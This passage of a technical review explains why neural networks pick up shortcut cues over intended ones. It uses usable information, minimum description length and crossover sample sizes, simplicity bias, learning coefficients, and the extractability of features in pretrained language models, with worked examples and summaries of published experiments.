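This holds if the gap in depth is large, few layers come after K, and exceptions are rare. The paper's formal assumptions don't guarantee it, so the proposition doesn't cover every difference in depth.

The measurements go in the expected direction. In the chest X-rays, the average depth was 53 layers and the conditional usable entropy, H_V(Y|X), was 0.117 for a dataset in which every sick patient had a drain. For a dataset in which none did, the values were 75 layers and 0.232. For ten classes of Japanese characters, adding a white patch whose position indicated the class reduced the average depth from 5.25 to 1.06 and the entropy from 0.0585 to 0.0024.

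Murali and colleagues conclude that the model learns the shortcut because the shortcut has more usable information than the core feature. This explanation doesn't fit the Japanese characters well. Without the patch, the network already extracted about 98% of the label's entropy from the characters, so the patch could add only about 2%. Yet the network trained with patches relied on them completely, scoring around 8% on ordinary characters, slightly worse than guessing.

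The Dominoes results lead to the same conclusion. ResNet-18 identified clothing with 98.95% accuracy and Japanese characters with 98.30% when the shortcut above them was hard. If the two classes are equally common and the network's probabilities are well calibrated, each accuracy corresponds to roughly 0.9 bits of usable information. The digits can provide at most 1 bit, but when they were the shortcut, the same network learned nothing useful about the clothing or the characters. If a model family can use both cues fully, they have the same usable information, so this measure, like Shannon's, does not distinguish between them.

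A more limited family would separate the cues. Prediction depth in effect uses a series of such families, because it records what a simple vote can extract after one layer, two layers and so on. Digits become usable after fewer layers than clothing. But much of the explanation then depends on which family is chosen, and the theory has no rule for choosing one. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct one. The choice seems to matter less among similar models. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* found that the pointwise scores of SNLI examples had correlations above 0.80 across four language models, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the test of grammatical judgement.

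Even with the right family, usable information depends on the best predictor in that family, however hard that predictor is to find. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units can represent the parity of 20 digits, so for that family the parity counts as a full bit of usable information, even if training never finds it. Hewitt and colleagues note that the measure doesn't account for how many examples a learner needs. Two cues can each have 1 bit of usable information even if one takes ten examples to learn and the other takes a million.

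## Description length and the amount of data at which a learner drops a shortcut

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, can take account of how hard a cue is to learn. It selects the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the model and to state the labels with the model's help. That may be a crude model of the background when the dataset is small and an elaborate model of the bird when it is large.

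### A message in two parts

When Alice sent Bob the labels for a set of images, both of them already had the classifier. Suppose now that Bob has only the images. Alice must first send him the classifier and then the labels, coded with its probabilities:

total length = L(model) + Σ −log₂ q(correct label).

The sum is the ordinary cross-entropy loss over the whole dataset. L(model) depends on the language in which Alice and Bob describe models. In the most general language, it is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the model, known as the model's Kolmogorov complexity, but no algorithm can compute this length in general. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) explains that the minimum description length principle avoids this problem by using a less powerful language. In any language, at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions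 of k bits or fewer, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out, so most predictors need long descriptions.

*Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (2023) traces the idea of minimising description length in neural networks to Hinton and van Camp, who in 1993 minimised the encoding length of a network's weights together with its error. Ordinary training minimises only the error, sometimes with a mild penalty on large weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) therefore treats the model's length as an extra term to add to the usual loss. If networks trained in the ordinary way behave as though their loss already included this term, that behaviour needs a separate explanation.

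### The crossover sample size

Suppose that in the running example it takes 200 bits to state a rule that reads the background and 2,000 bits to state one that reads the bird. These costs are invented. The background rule leaves 0.286 bits of loss per label and the bird rule leaves none, so for N images the totals are

background: 200 + 0.286N
bird: 2,000.

They are equal when N is 1,800/0.286, or about 6,300. With fewer images the background rule gives the shorter message, and with more images the bird rule does. For any shortcut S and intended cue C, the crossover sample size is

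N* = (L_C − L_S) / (ℓ_S − ℓ_C),

where L is the cost of stating each rule and ℓ is its loss per example. Because the bird always gives the correct label, the denominator here is simply H(Y|S), the remaining label entropy. With the same two model costs, shortcuts of different strength give these crossovers:

| Images in which S agrees with the label | Left for C (bits) | Crossover sample size |
|---|---|---|
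| 75% | 0.811 | 2,200 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 6,300 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 22,300 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

The label entropy that remains once the background is known therefore affects when the learner drops the shortcut. If the background were uninformative, the only alternative to the bird rule would be to send each label in full at 1 bit, and the rule would save more than the 2,000 bits needed to describe it after 2,000 images. The 95% shortcut takes only 200 bits to describe and saves that many after 280 images. Switching from the shortcut to the bird rule then saves only 0.286 bits per image instead of 1, so the learner switches at 6,300 images.

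The length of the model's description also distinguishes between cues that the other measures rank equally. If both cues determine the label, the cue that needs the shorter model description gives the shorter total message at every dataset size. This fits the Dominoes experiments of Murali and colleagues, in which ResNet-18 ignored a perfect shortcut that was harder to recognize than the clothing image below it.

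The loss term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which images the background rule gets wrong. Among 1,000 training images, 50 have the wrong background, and specifying which 50 takes about 282 bits. Coding the labels with the background rule takes 286 bits. A network that uses the background and memorises the exceptions therefore moves these bits from the labels to the model. This matters because many networks, including the one that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, classify every training image correctly by the end of training.

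### Model cost as an area under a learning curve

Marty and colleagues replaced invented costs with measured ones in their March 2026 paper. They used prequential coding, which never sends the model explicitly. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and the same training recipe. Alice sends the first label using the untrained network's probabilities. Both then train on that label, use the result to code the next one, and continue in this way. The message has length

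Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. At the end, Bob can train the final model himself at no further cost, so the message has conveyed the labels and the model together. Subtracting what the labels would have cost under the final model p_N leaves an estimate of the model's own description length:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

The model's description length is the area between the curve of loss against number of training examples and the curve's final level. For example, if a network's loss is 0.7 bits above its final level on the first 200 examples, 0.2 bits above it on the next 300 and at that level after that, the model's description length is 140 + 60 = 200 bits. A model has a short description if the network learns it from few examples.

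Retraining after every label would take far too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained from scratch at exponentially spaced dataset sizes and used each network to encode the next block of labels. To measure the description length for one cue, they shuffled all the others so only that cue could help predict the labels. They then measured the trained model's loss per example on held-out images from the original task.

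A network trained on fewer examples may learn a rough version of a cue, such as the general outline of a digit, which takes fewer bits to describe but predicts less well. Marty and colleagues include these partly trained versions among the candidates. They predict that, at each dataset size, a network will rely on the cue used by the candidate with the smallest total description length.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

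The test images come from EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits, and the task is to decide whether a digit is 5 or higher. The intended cue is the digit's shape. Marty and colleagues also coloured each digit red or green and, in some experiments, put a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. The images belong to two environments, in which the colours have opposite meanings. Each environment has its own fixed set of watermarks, which are random 32-bit patterns.

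In Scenario A, the shape always gives the correct label and there is no watermark. A quarter of the images come from the environment with the reversed colours, so colour alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. This is the standard shortcut problem, in which a simple cue is less accurate than the intended one.

In Scenario B, the shape is the simpler cue. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random before colouring the digits, so the shape predicts the label correctly only 85% of the time and supplies 0.39 bits of information about it. Half of the images come from each environment, so colour alone carries no information about the label. Each environment has its own 50 watermarks, and a network that has memorised all 100 can use the watermark to identify the environment and therefore which label each colour indicates. Watermark and colour together thus determine the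 label with certainty, although the watermark alone is also uninformative, which is the same synergy as in the XOR example.

Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on datasets of many sizes, with ten runs for each size up to 500 examples and three for each larger size. They tested each network on images in which only one cue matched the label to see which cue it used. They also shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

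The networks in Scenario A relied on colour when the dataset was small and on shape when it was large. In Scenario B, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes, and the networks then shifted to relying on the watermarks. Marty and colleagues report that both switches came at the dataset sizes the theory predicted, although the networks changed gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

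They then varied the task. Making the colour less reliable in Scenario A brought the switch to shape forward, as the crossover formula implies, because each example then costs more under the colour rule. Making the shape less reliable in Scenario B brought forward the switch to the watermarks. Adding more watermarks delayed it. (One of the paper's captions gives the opposite direction for this last effect, but the text and the formula agree on a delay.)

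Across all the configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Correlation alone is a weak test, because it would be perfect even if every prediction were too low by the same factor. Marty and colleagues also plot the predicted values against the observed ones and stress that the points lie close to the line of equality. This is better evidence that the theory predicts the actual values correctly, at least for these images and networks.

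### Why more data can make things worse

More data helps in Scenario A and eventually hurts in Scenario B. In both cases, it leads the learner to favour whatever predicts the training labels best, however long its description is, and in Scenario B that isn't the intended cue.

Both effects can occur in a variant of the bird task. Suppose leaves hide part of some birds, so the bird indicates the right class in only 98% of images. Each photograph also carries its photographer's mark, and every photographer took pictures of only one class. The marks determine the label in the training set but are useless for pictures by other photographers, and there are so many marks that memorising them takes 10,000 bits.

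| Rule | Cost to state (bits) | Loss per label (bits) | Shortest total for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 200 | 0.286 | fewer than 12,400 images |
| Bird | 2,000 | 0.141 | 12,400 to 56,600 images |
| Photographers' marks | 10,000 | 0 | more than 56,600 images |

Marty and colleagues call the middle range a robustness window. Its lower end is the amount of data needed to rule out the simple shortcut, and its upper end is the amount at which using a complex but more predictive cue makes the total description shorter. They suggest that limiting the training data can therefore act as a form of regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model from becoming too complex. Using this advice requires knowing where the window ends, which depends on description lengths that are hard to measure.

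The window may not exist. If memorising the marks took only 3,000 bits, the marks would replace the background directly at about 9,800 images, and the bird rule would never give the shortest message. The experiments demonstrate the window's lower and upper limits in different tasks, because Scenario A has no watermark and colour alone is uninformative in Scenario B.

### Rules that combine cues

The candidates in the theory use separate cues, which Marty and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. This matters a great deal in the bird task with leaves. Suppose a rule uses both the bird and the background and takes 2,200 bits to describe. If the two cues err independently within each class, this combined rule leaves only 0.069 bits per label to encode. It gives a shorter message than the bird rule from about 2,800 images on and replaces the background rule at about 9,200. The bird rule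 is therefore never the best choice, and the window in the table disappears.

In general, if the cost of a shortcut simply adds to the cost of the rest of the rule, a learner that already uses the intended cue has reason to keep the shortcut whenever

N · I(Y;S|C) > L_S.

Because the left side grows with the dataset, a shortcut with a short description stays in the best model permanently if it adds any information beyond what the intended cue gives. The harm may be slight. If the bird predicts the label correctly 98% of the time and the background does so 95% of the time, the combined rule's best guess still follows the bird, though its probabilities are wrong when the backgrounds become random. If the bird were right only 90% of the time, the best guess would follow the background whenever the two disagreed.

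The coloured digits avoid this complication. In Scenario A, the shape is always right, so colour adds no information. In Scenario B, colour alone adds no information to the shape, and the shape adds none once the watermark and colour are both known. The clean switches therefore don't show what happens when several cues are each partly reliable, as they probably are in most real tasks. Marty and colleagues suggest that hybrid rules explain why the networks changed gradually, and they leave partly predictive cues for future work.

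The benchmark is also semi-synthetic, because it adds artificial colours and watermarks to real handwriting. Marty and colleagues say they used toy images and small networks to limit computation, since every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch. A test on natural photographs would face a further obstacle, because it is hard to shuffle the backgrounds of ordinary photographs without changing the animals. Shuffling would be possible with Waterbirds, because its birds are pasted onto their backgrounds.

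### Simple, or just quickly learned

The theory explains a network's choice of cue by the cue's simplicity, but it measures simplicity by how quickly the same kind of network learns the cue. The explanation therefore risks being circular, since we would already expect networks trained on little data to rely on cues they can learn from little data.

A short calculation shows how close the two ideas are. Let ℓ(n) be a network's loss after it has learned one cue from n examples, and consider the version trained on m examples. Its description length is the area above its final loss, and coding N labels with it costs Nℓ(m), assuming that its loss on the original task is the same. The total is

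∫₀ᵐ [ℓ(n) − ℓ(m)] dn + Nℓ(m).

The derivative of the total with respect to m is (N − m)ℓ′(m). As long as the loss keeps falling, this is negative for every m below N, so the total is smallest for the version trained on all N examples. That smallest total is the area under the learning curve from 0 to N. Applying the theory therefore means comparing two learning curves of the same network and choosing the cue on which it would have accumulated less loss.

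That is still a prediction that could fail. A simpler rule is that the network uses whichever cue has the lower loss at the current dataset size. Suppose a network learns the background almost at once, while its loss on the bird stays at 1 bit for 2,000 examples and then drops to zero. The current losses cross at 2,000 examples, but the accumulated losses cross at about 6,300. Real learning curves fall more smoothly, which may narrow the gap. Marty and colleagues don't compare their predictions with those of the simpler rule, so it isn't clear how much of the predictions' success requires description length.

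The learning curves also come from networks that had only one useful cue, whereas the prediction concerns networks with several, where learning one cue may affect progress on another. The number of watermarks indicates complexity independently of any learning curve, because a larger set of random patterns takes more bits to memorise. The observed delay is therefore evidence that a cue's complexity matters in its own right.

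The measurement can't show why this network needs fewer bits for colour than for shape. That depends on the network's design and its previous training. Marty and colleagues propose that pretraining gives a network some of the structure in advance, which shortens the description of the robust solution. If pretraining shortened the description of the bird rule from 2,000 to 500 bits, the crossover with a 95% shortcut would fall from 6,300 images to about 1,050.

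### Simple functions fill more of the parameter space

An independent reason to expect short descriptions comes from counting the settings of a network's weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked how likely a network with random weights is to compute a given function f. They applied a bound from algorithmic information theory:

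P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an approximation to the function's Kolmogorov complexity and the constants a and b don't depend on the function.

An ideal code uses −log₂ P(f) bits to describe a function with probability P(f), so common functions get short descriptions. Bayes' rule multiplies P(f) by the probability that the function gives to the labels. Taking the negative logarithm of this product gives the function's description length plus its loss, which is the length of the two-part message. A learner that picked functions according to this rule would have the same crossover as Alice.

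To test the bound, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10 billion random weight settings for a small network with seven binary inputs, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of those inputs. The functions that came up often were all simple, as measured by how much a compression method shortens the list of their 128 outputs. They estimate that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. In a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs, probability was also closely related to a different measure of complexity.

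The bound only limits how common complex functions can be. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the theory describes the form a bias toward simple functions would take, but doesn't prove that the bias exists. The evidence for it is experimental. To apply it to training, they also explicitly assume that gradient descent picks almost uniformly among the weight settings that fit the training data.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of networks' bias toward simple functions to see whether it affects performance on unseen inputs. They weakened the bias in ten-layer tanh networks by widening the spread of the initial random weights. They trained the networks to learn a function from 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the target function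 was simple, and both kinds did poorly when it was very complex.

The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. At the narrowest spread highlighted, the bias cancels this growth almost exactly, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. At the widest, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that a random network usually computes one of them.

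These experiments concern ordinary generalisation, with no shortcut and no change between training and testing, but one finding is relevant to shortcuts. The networks with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target, even though they had fitted all 64 training examples. If a crude rule and a subtle one both fit the data, this bias favours the crude one, even when the designers wanted the subtle one.

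The assumption about gradient descent also has some support. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), cites a comparison across many datasets and network designs in which training produced functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling of weights would. Mingard and colleagues found the same close match in their seven-input system. The match is only approximate, so training could still favour some solutions for other reasons.

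### A choice among perfect cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) applied the parameter-space argument to shortcuts. They trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each determined the label, so the four cues were equally predictive. They then tested the networks on drawings in which the cues disagreed.

All three types of network relied much more on colour than on other cues. A fully connected network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, used almost nothing else. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also learned scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, the networks relied on scale instead.

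The researchers estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn it with a training error below 1%. They also estimated how much of the parameter space leads to each solution. They took a network that used one cue, perturbed its weights, retrained it, and measured how large a perturbation it took to make it use a different cue.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet20's preference | Rank by size of region |
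|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the cues by complexity gives exactly the order of preference. Ranking them by how much of the parameter space their solutions take up gives the same order, except that shape and scale are swapped. With only four cues, that swap is a noticeable exception to the proposed explanation, which is that learners prefer simple cues because their solutions take up more of the space.

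The parameter counts partly address the objection about circularity, because they measure the size of network that a cue requires, whereas prequential coding measures the number of examples. But the counts depend on ResNet20 and on whether training succeeds, so they are not a neutral measure of Kolmogorov complexity. None of the networks the researchers tried could fully memorise the orientation labels, which may be due as much to the difficulty of training as to the length of the shortest rule.

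When ethnicity, gender and age each determined the label in photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity first, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces in which all three agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

A preference for simplicity helps a learner find the intended rule unless a simpler shortcut also fits the data, in which case it hurts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts Occam's razor in general, but argues that a trivial solution to a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades should be treated with suspicion. One of its methods uses a small network to detect shortcuts, on the reasoning that whatever such a network can solve is probably too easy.

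### When the cost of a model grows with the data

The crossover formula assumes that each model has a fixed description length, but a network's weights are real numbers, so Alice has to decide how many digits of each to send. More data justifies more digits. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, an error of about 1/√n in each parameter is small enough for n examples. Stating a parameter that precisely takes about ½ log n bits, so the whole model takes about (d/2) log n bits.

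This overcharges for neural networks, in which many different weight settings compute the same function. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, replaces d/2 with a smaller number λ, the learning coefficient. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to a two-part code. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose predictions are within a small error ε of the best ones. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Alice can specify a region of this size with

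log [total volume / V(ε)] ≈ λ log(1/ε)

bits. An error of about 1/n is as fine as n examples can justify, which gives a model cost of about λ log n. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

A function that tolerates large changes in the weights has a small λ and a short description. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98 for a fit that excluded some checkpoints. The estimates of λ are sensitive to the method's settings, and the true values for such large models are unknown.

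With this model cost, the crossover between a shortcut and an intended cue comes where

N(ℓ_S − ℓ_C) = (λ_C − λ_S) log₂ N,

leaving out smaller terms. If the difference in λ is 143, the 95% shortcut in the running example still loses its advantage at about 6,300 images. The 99% shortcut now keeps its advantage until about 25,900 images instead of 22,300, because the bird rule becomes more expensive as the dataset grows.

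*Patterning* (2026) explains that among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower λ. By the formula, a perfect shortcut's advantage grows with log N, whereas fixed description lengths gave it a constant lead of 1,800 bits. More data from the same source would therefore strengthen the preference for the shortcut.

Low λ is a different kind of simplicity from short program length. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies Turing machines (idealised computers) that make random errors when reading their code. Two programs with identical outputs can differ in how well they withstand these errors, and so in λ. A program that corrects its own errors may have a low λ even though the extra code makes it longer.

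Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a one-sided connection between the two. They start from the Solomonoff distribution, which gives each string of data a probability by summing over all the programs that produce it, with shorter programs counting for more. The code length under this distribution is at most

n · loss + λ log n + smaller terms,

where the smaller terms include a constant for describing the statistical model. Their proof builds a single program that picks random weights and specifies them more finely as it produces more data. The program limits the error it makes at step t to 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 however long it runs, so its probabilities always stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian ones. Since the result is only an upper limit, other programs may describe the same data more briefly.

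These results about λ all concern Bayesian learning or the existence of good codes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. One could test this by estimating λ for a network that relies on the background and for one that relies on the bird, then checking whether networks trained on increasingly large sets of images switch from background to bird at the dataset size the formula predicts.

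## How easily cues can be read from a pretrained model

Earlier training on other data can shorten the description of a cue before a network is trained on any labels for its new task. Language models such as BERT first learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text (pretraining). Researchers then train them further on a smaller labelled dataset (fine-tuning). If pretraining makes one cue easier to read from the model's internal representations than another, that cue has a shorter description at the start of fine-tuning, even if both predict the labels equally well.

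### Two learning curves with the same end

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal representations. Researchers usually score probes by accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov instead score them by description length, which they estimate with prequential coding and other methods.

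Suppose two probes each learn a balanced two-way property from 10,000 examples and end with the same accuracy and a loss of 0.1 bits per label. Alice sends the labels in four blocks, and encodes each block after the first with a probe trained on the earlier ones:

| Labels | First property (bits per label) | Second property (bits per label) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–500 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 501–2,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
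| 2,001–10,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1,170 bits | 4,900 bits |

Encoding either set of labels with the final probes would take 1,000 bits. The probes themselves account for the other 170 and 3,900 bits. Accuracy depends only on where each curve ends, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

Voita and Titov found a case in ELMo, a language model from 2018, where probe accuracy was misleading. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict a tag randomly assigned to each word, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. Using ELMo's lowest layer, the probes got 93.7% of the real tags and 96.3% of the random ones right, so by accuracy ELMo seems to encode the random tags better. But the real tags had a shorter description length, taking 173 kilobits to send compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy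 gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by description length gave the right order in all ten.

They also compared ELMo with a copy with random weights above the lowest layer. In the next layer up, pretraining raised part-of-speech accuracy only from 95.7% to 97.8%, but shortened the code by a third, from 294 to 192 kilobits.

### Extractability and counterexamples

Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would use the weaker cue (shared words) when it can read the stronger one (who did what to whom).

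One proposal is that whether a model uses the shortcut or the intended cue depends on two factors. The first is *relative extractability*, the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the intended cue. A higher ratio means that the intended cue is easier to read relative to the shortcut. The second is the share of training examples that are counterexamples to the shortcut, meaning that they contain the shortcut without the intended cue.

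In their experiments, the intended cue always determines the label. Training starts with equal numbers of examples that have both cues and examples that have neither, and the researchers then introduce a share p of counterexamples. The remaining label entropy is

H(Y|S) = (1 + p)/2 · h[(1 − p)/(1 + p)],

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For the shares they tested, this gives:

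| Counterexamples | Left for the intended cue (bits per label) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.071 |
| 5% | 0.238 |
| 10% | 0.376 |
| 20% | 0.551 |
| 50% | 0.689 |

Extractability and counterexamples resemble the two parts of the crossover formula. Extractability concerns the description lengths of the rules, and counterexamples determine how many bits the intended cue saves on each label.

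Lovering and colleagues first tested a small network that had not been pretrained, using 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to learn. When the intended cue was the presence of the number 1, which took 290 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples were counterexamples. When the intended cue was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took 398,000 bits, the network kept using the shortcut even with a large share of counterexamples.

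The crossover formula agrees with both results. Even at 50% counterexamples, the harder cue could save only about 138,000 bits over the whole dataset, less than its own code length. That code length is suspect because it exceeds the 200,000 bits needed to send the 200,000 labels with no model. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting on the small early blocks. The figures are therefore better for ranking cues than for measuring how many bits each one requires.

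The main experiments used four pretrained language models and a simpler network with pretrained word vectors (GloVe). The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the intended cue was a verb that agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both cues. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it a counterexample.

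There were 20 such pairs of cues, and fine-tuning started from 2,000 examples for each. For every pair, the researchers found the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model scored above 0.99 on F1. They then correlated this share with relative extractability, by rank:

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

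The negative signs mean that models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended cue was relatively easy to read. When the intended cue was easier to read than the shortcut, models tended to use it even if the two cues always occurred together in training.

With only 20 pairs, these correlations are imprecise. For GPT-2, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.07 to −0.77, and even that assumes the pairs are independent, although they all come from three grammatical constructions. The evidence for *relative* extractability also varies by model. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's description length alone gives a correlation of −0.73, so taking the intended cue into account hardly helps. When Lovering and colleagues instead measured extractability by the area under the validation loss curve, the correlation for the GloVe network fell to about zero. That network could learn the intended cue in only 11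 of the 20 tasks, even in isolation.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the question to reinforcement learning and found a similar bias.

### How much pretraining it takes

Lovering and colleagues compared cues in models that were already pretrained. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining by training twelve versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion.

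Each of the 20 tasks paired a linguistic cue, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with a surface cue, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Either cue was enough to predict the label during fine-tuning, but the two cues predicted opposite labels for the test sentences. Control tasks with only one cue tested whether a model could learn each cue by itself. Most models could, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic cues.

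Models that could learn a linguistic cue did not necessarily prefer it. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent linguistic preference when the training sentences included no counterexamples, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. For the other models, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, in which the label followed the linguistic cue and contradicted the surface cue.

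The crossover formula gives a rough estimate, from these shares, of how many more bits the linguistic rule needed than the surface rule. With 10,000 balanced training sentences, the linguistic cue would save 114, 295 and 808 bits at the three shares. The third column below lists these calculated values, which are not measurements from the paper.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples at the switch | Implied extra cost of the linguistic rule |
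|---|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete switch by 1% | more than 808 bits |
| 10 million and 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 295 to 808 bits |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 114 to 295 bits |
| about 30 billion | about 0% | about 0 bits |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early but learn much later that these features matter. Their control tasks measured how well a model did after fine-tuning, not how quickly it learned, so the late preference for linguistic features could just mean that these cues kept getting easier to extract after models could already learn them. Measuring description lengths for the same twelve models would help separate the two explanations.

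The averages also hide large differences between cues. Most models didn't rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied on capitalisation far more than on any linguistic cue. The increase from 1 billion to 30 billion words also added new kinds of text, since the smaller datasets contained only Wikipedia and self-published books, whereas RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and other web pages.

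A shortcut learned in pretraining can also survive fine-tuning. *LEVI* (2024) gives the example of a linear model with a nonzero pretrained weight on a misleading input. If that input is zero throughout the fine-tuning data, the gradient for its weight is also zero. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the weight unchanged, and the misleading input still affects the model's predictions whenever it is nonzero in later data.

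### A test on newer language models

The models in these two studies are old and small by current standards. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a write-up from 2026, describes similar tests on Qwen3-1.7B and several larger models. It covers 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text, including language, tone, capital letters and lying. In each training set, each feature in the pair determined the label. For example, all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the fine-tuned model sorted them by language.

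The researchers gave each feature a single strength, like a chess rating, and used the difference between two strengths to predict which feature a classifier would follow. For fine-tuned models, the predictions were right 92.4% of the time on pairs that weren't used to fit the strengths. The rankings carried over well to four other models, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92.

They obtained separate strengths for linear probes, which leave the language model unchanged. For these, a short calculation shows why one of two perfect cues wins. Suppose cue A shifts the model's average internal activations by +a or −a from a baseline m, and cue B shifts them by +b or −b. The two training classes then have averages m + a + b and m − a − b, and a simple linear probe scores text along the direction a + b. When the cues disagree, the average is m + a − b, and its score relative to the baseline is

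(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore follows whichever cue shifts the activations more, although both carry the same bits about the label.

This explains fine-tuned models less well. Strengths for probes and fine-tuned models had a rank correlation of 0.63. Measuring the shift where the model is about to answer, instead of averaging over the passage, raised its correlation with fine-tuned strength to 0.85. Fine-tuned models also relied on some planted strings far more than expected from the size of those strings' shifts.

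When the researchers added counterexamples, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues and Warstadt and colleagues varied only the share, so their results can't separate the effect of share from that of number. Description length predicts roughly the same pattern the researchers found. If a shortcut is wrong on 50 of 1,000 balanced labels, a better rule could save up to 286 bits. With 10,000 labels, it could save up to 454 bits if the number of errors stays at 50, and 2,864 bits if the share stays the same, which means 500 errors.

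An automated AI research system did part of the work for the write-up. The main author thinks that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The tests measured shifts in activations rather than description lengths, so they support the general idea of extractability more than Lovering and colleagues' particular measure of it.

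### Circularity and cause

Measuring a cue's cost before fine-tuning seems to answer the objection that the theory explains what a network learns by how quickly it learns it. Lovering and colleagues' scores only partly do so. To compute them, they let the whole model change during training, so each score is itself a fine-tuning curve. For the intended cue, they trained the model to tell examples with both cues from counterexamples, which is the same distinction it has to make to stop using the shortcut in the main task. (On the number sequences, where they could also measure the intended cue without the shortcut present, the ranking of the cues stayed the same.)

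The objection applies less to the shift in activations, because measuring it requires no training on the new task. But the shift does not explain why pretraining made one cue more prominent than another.

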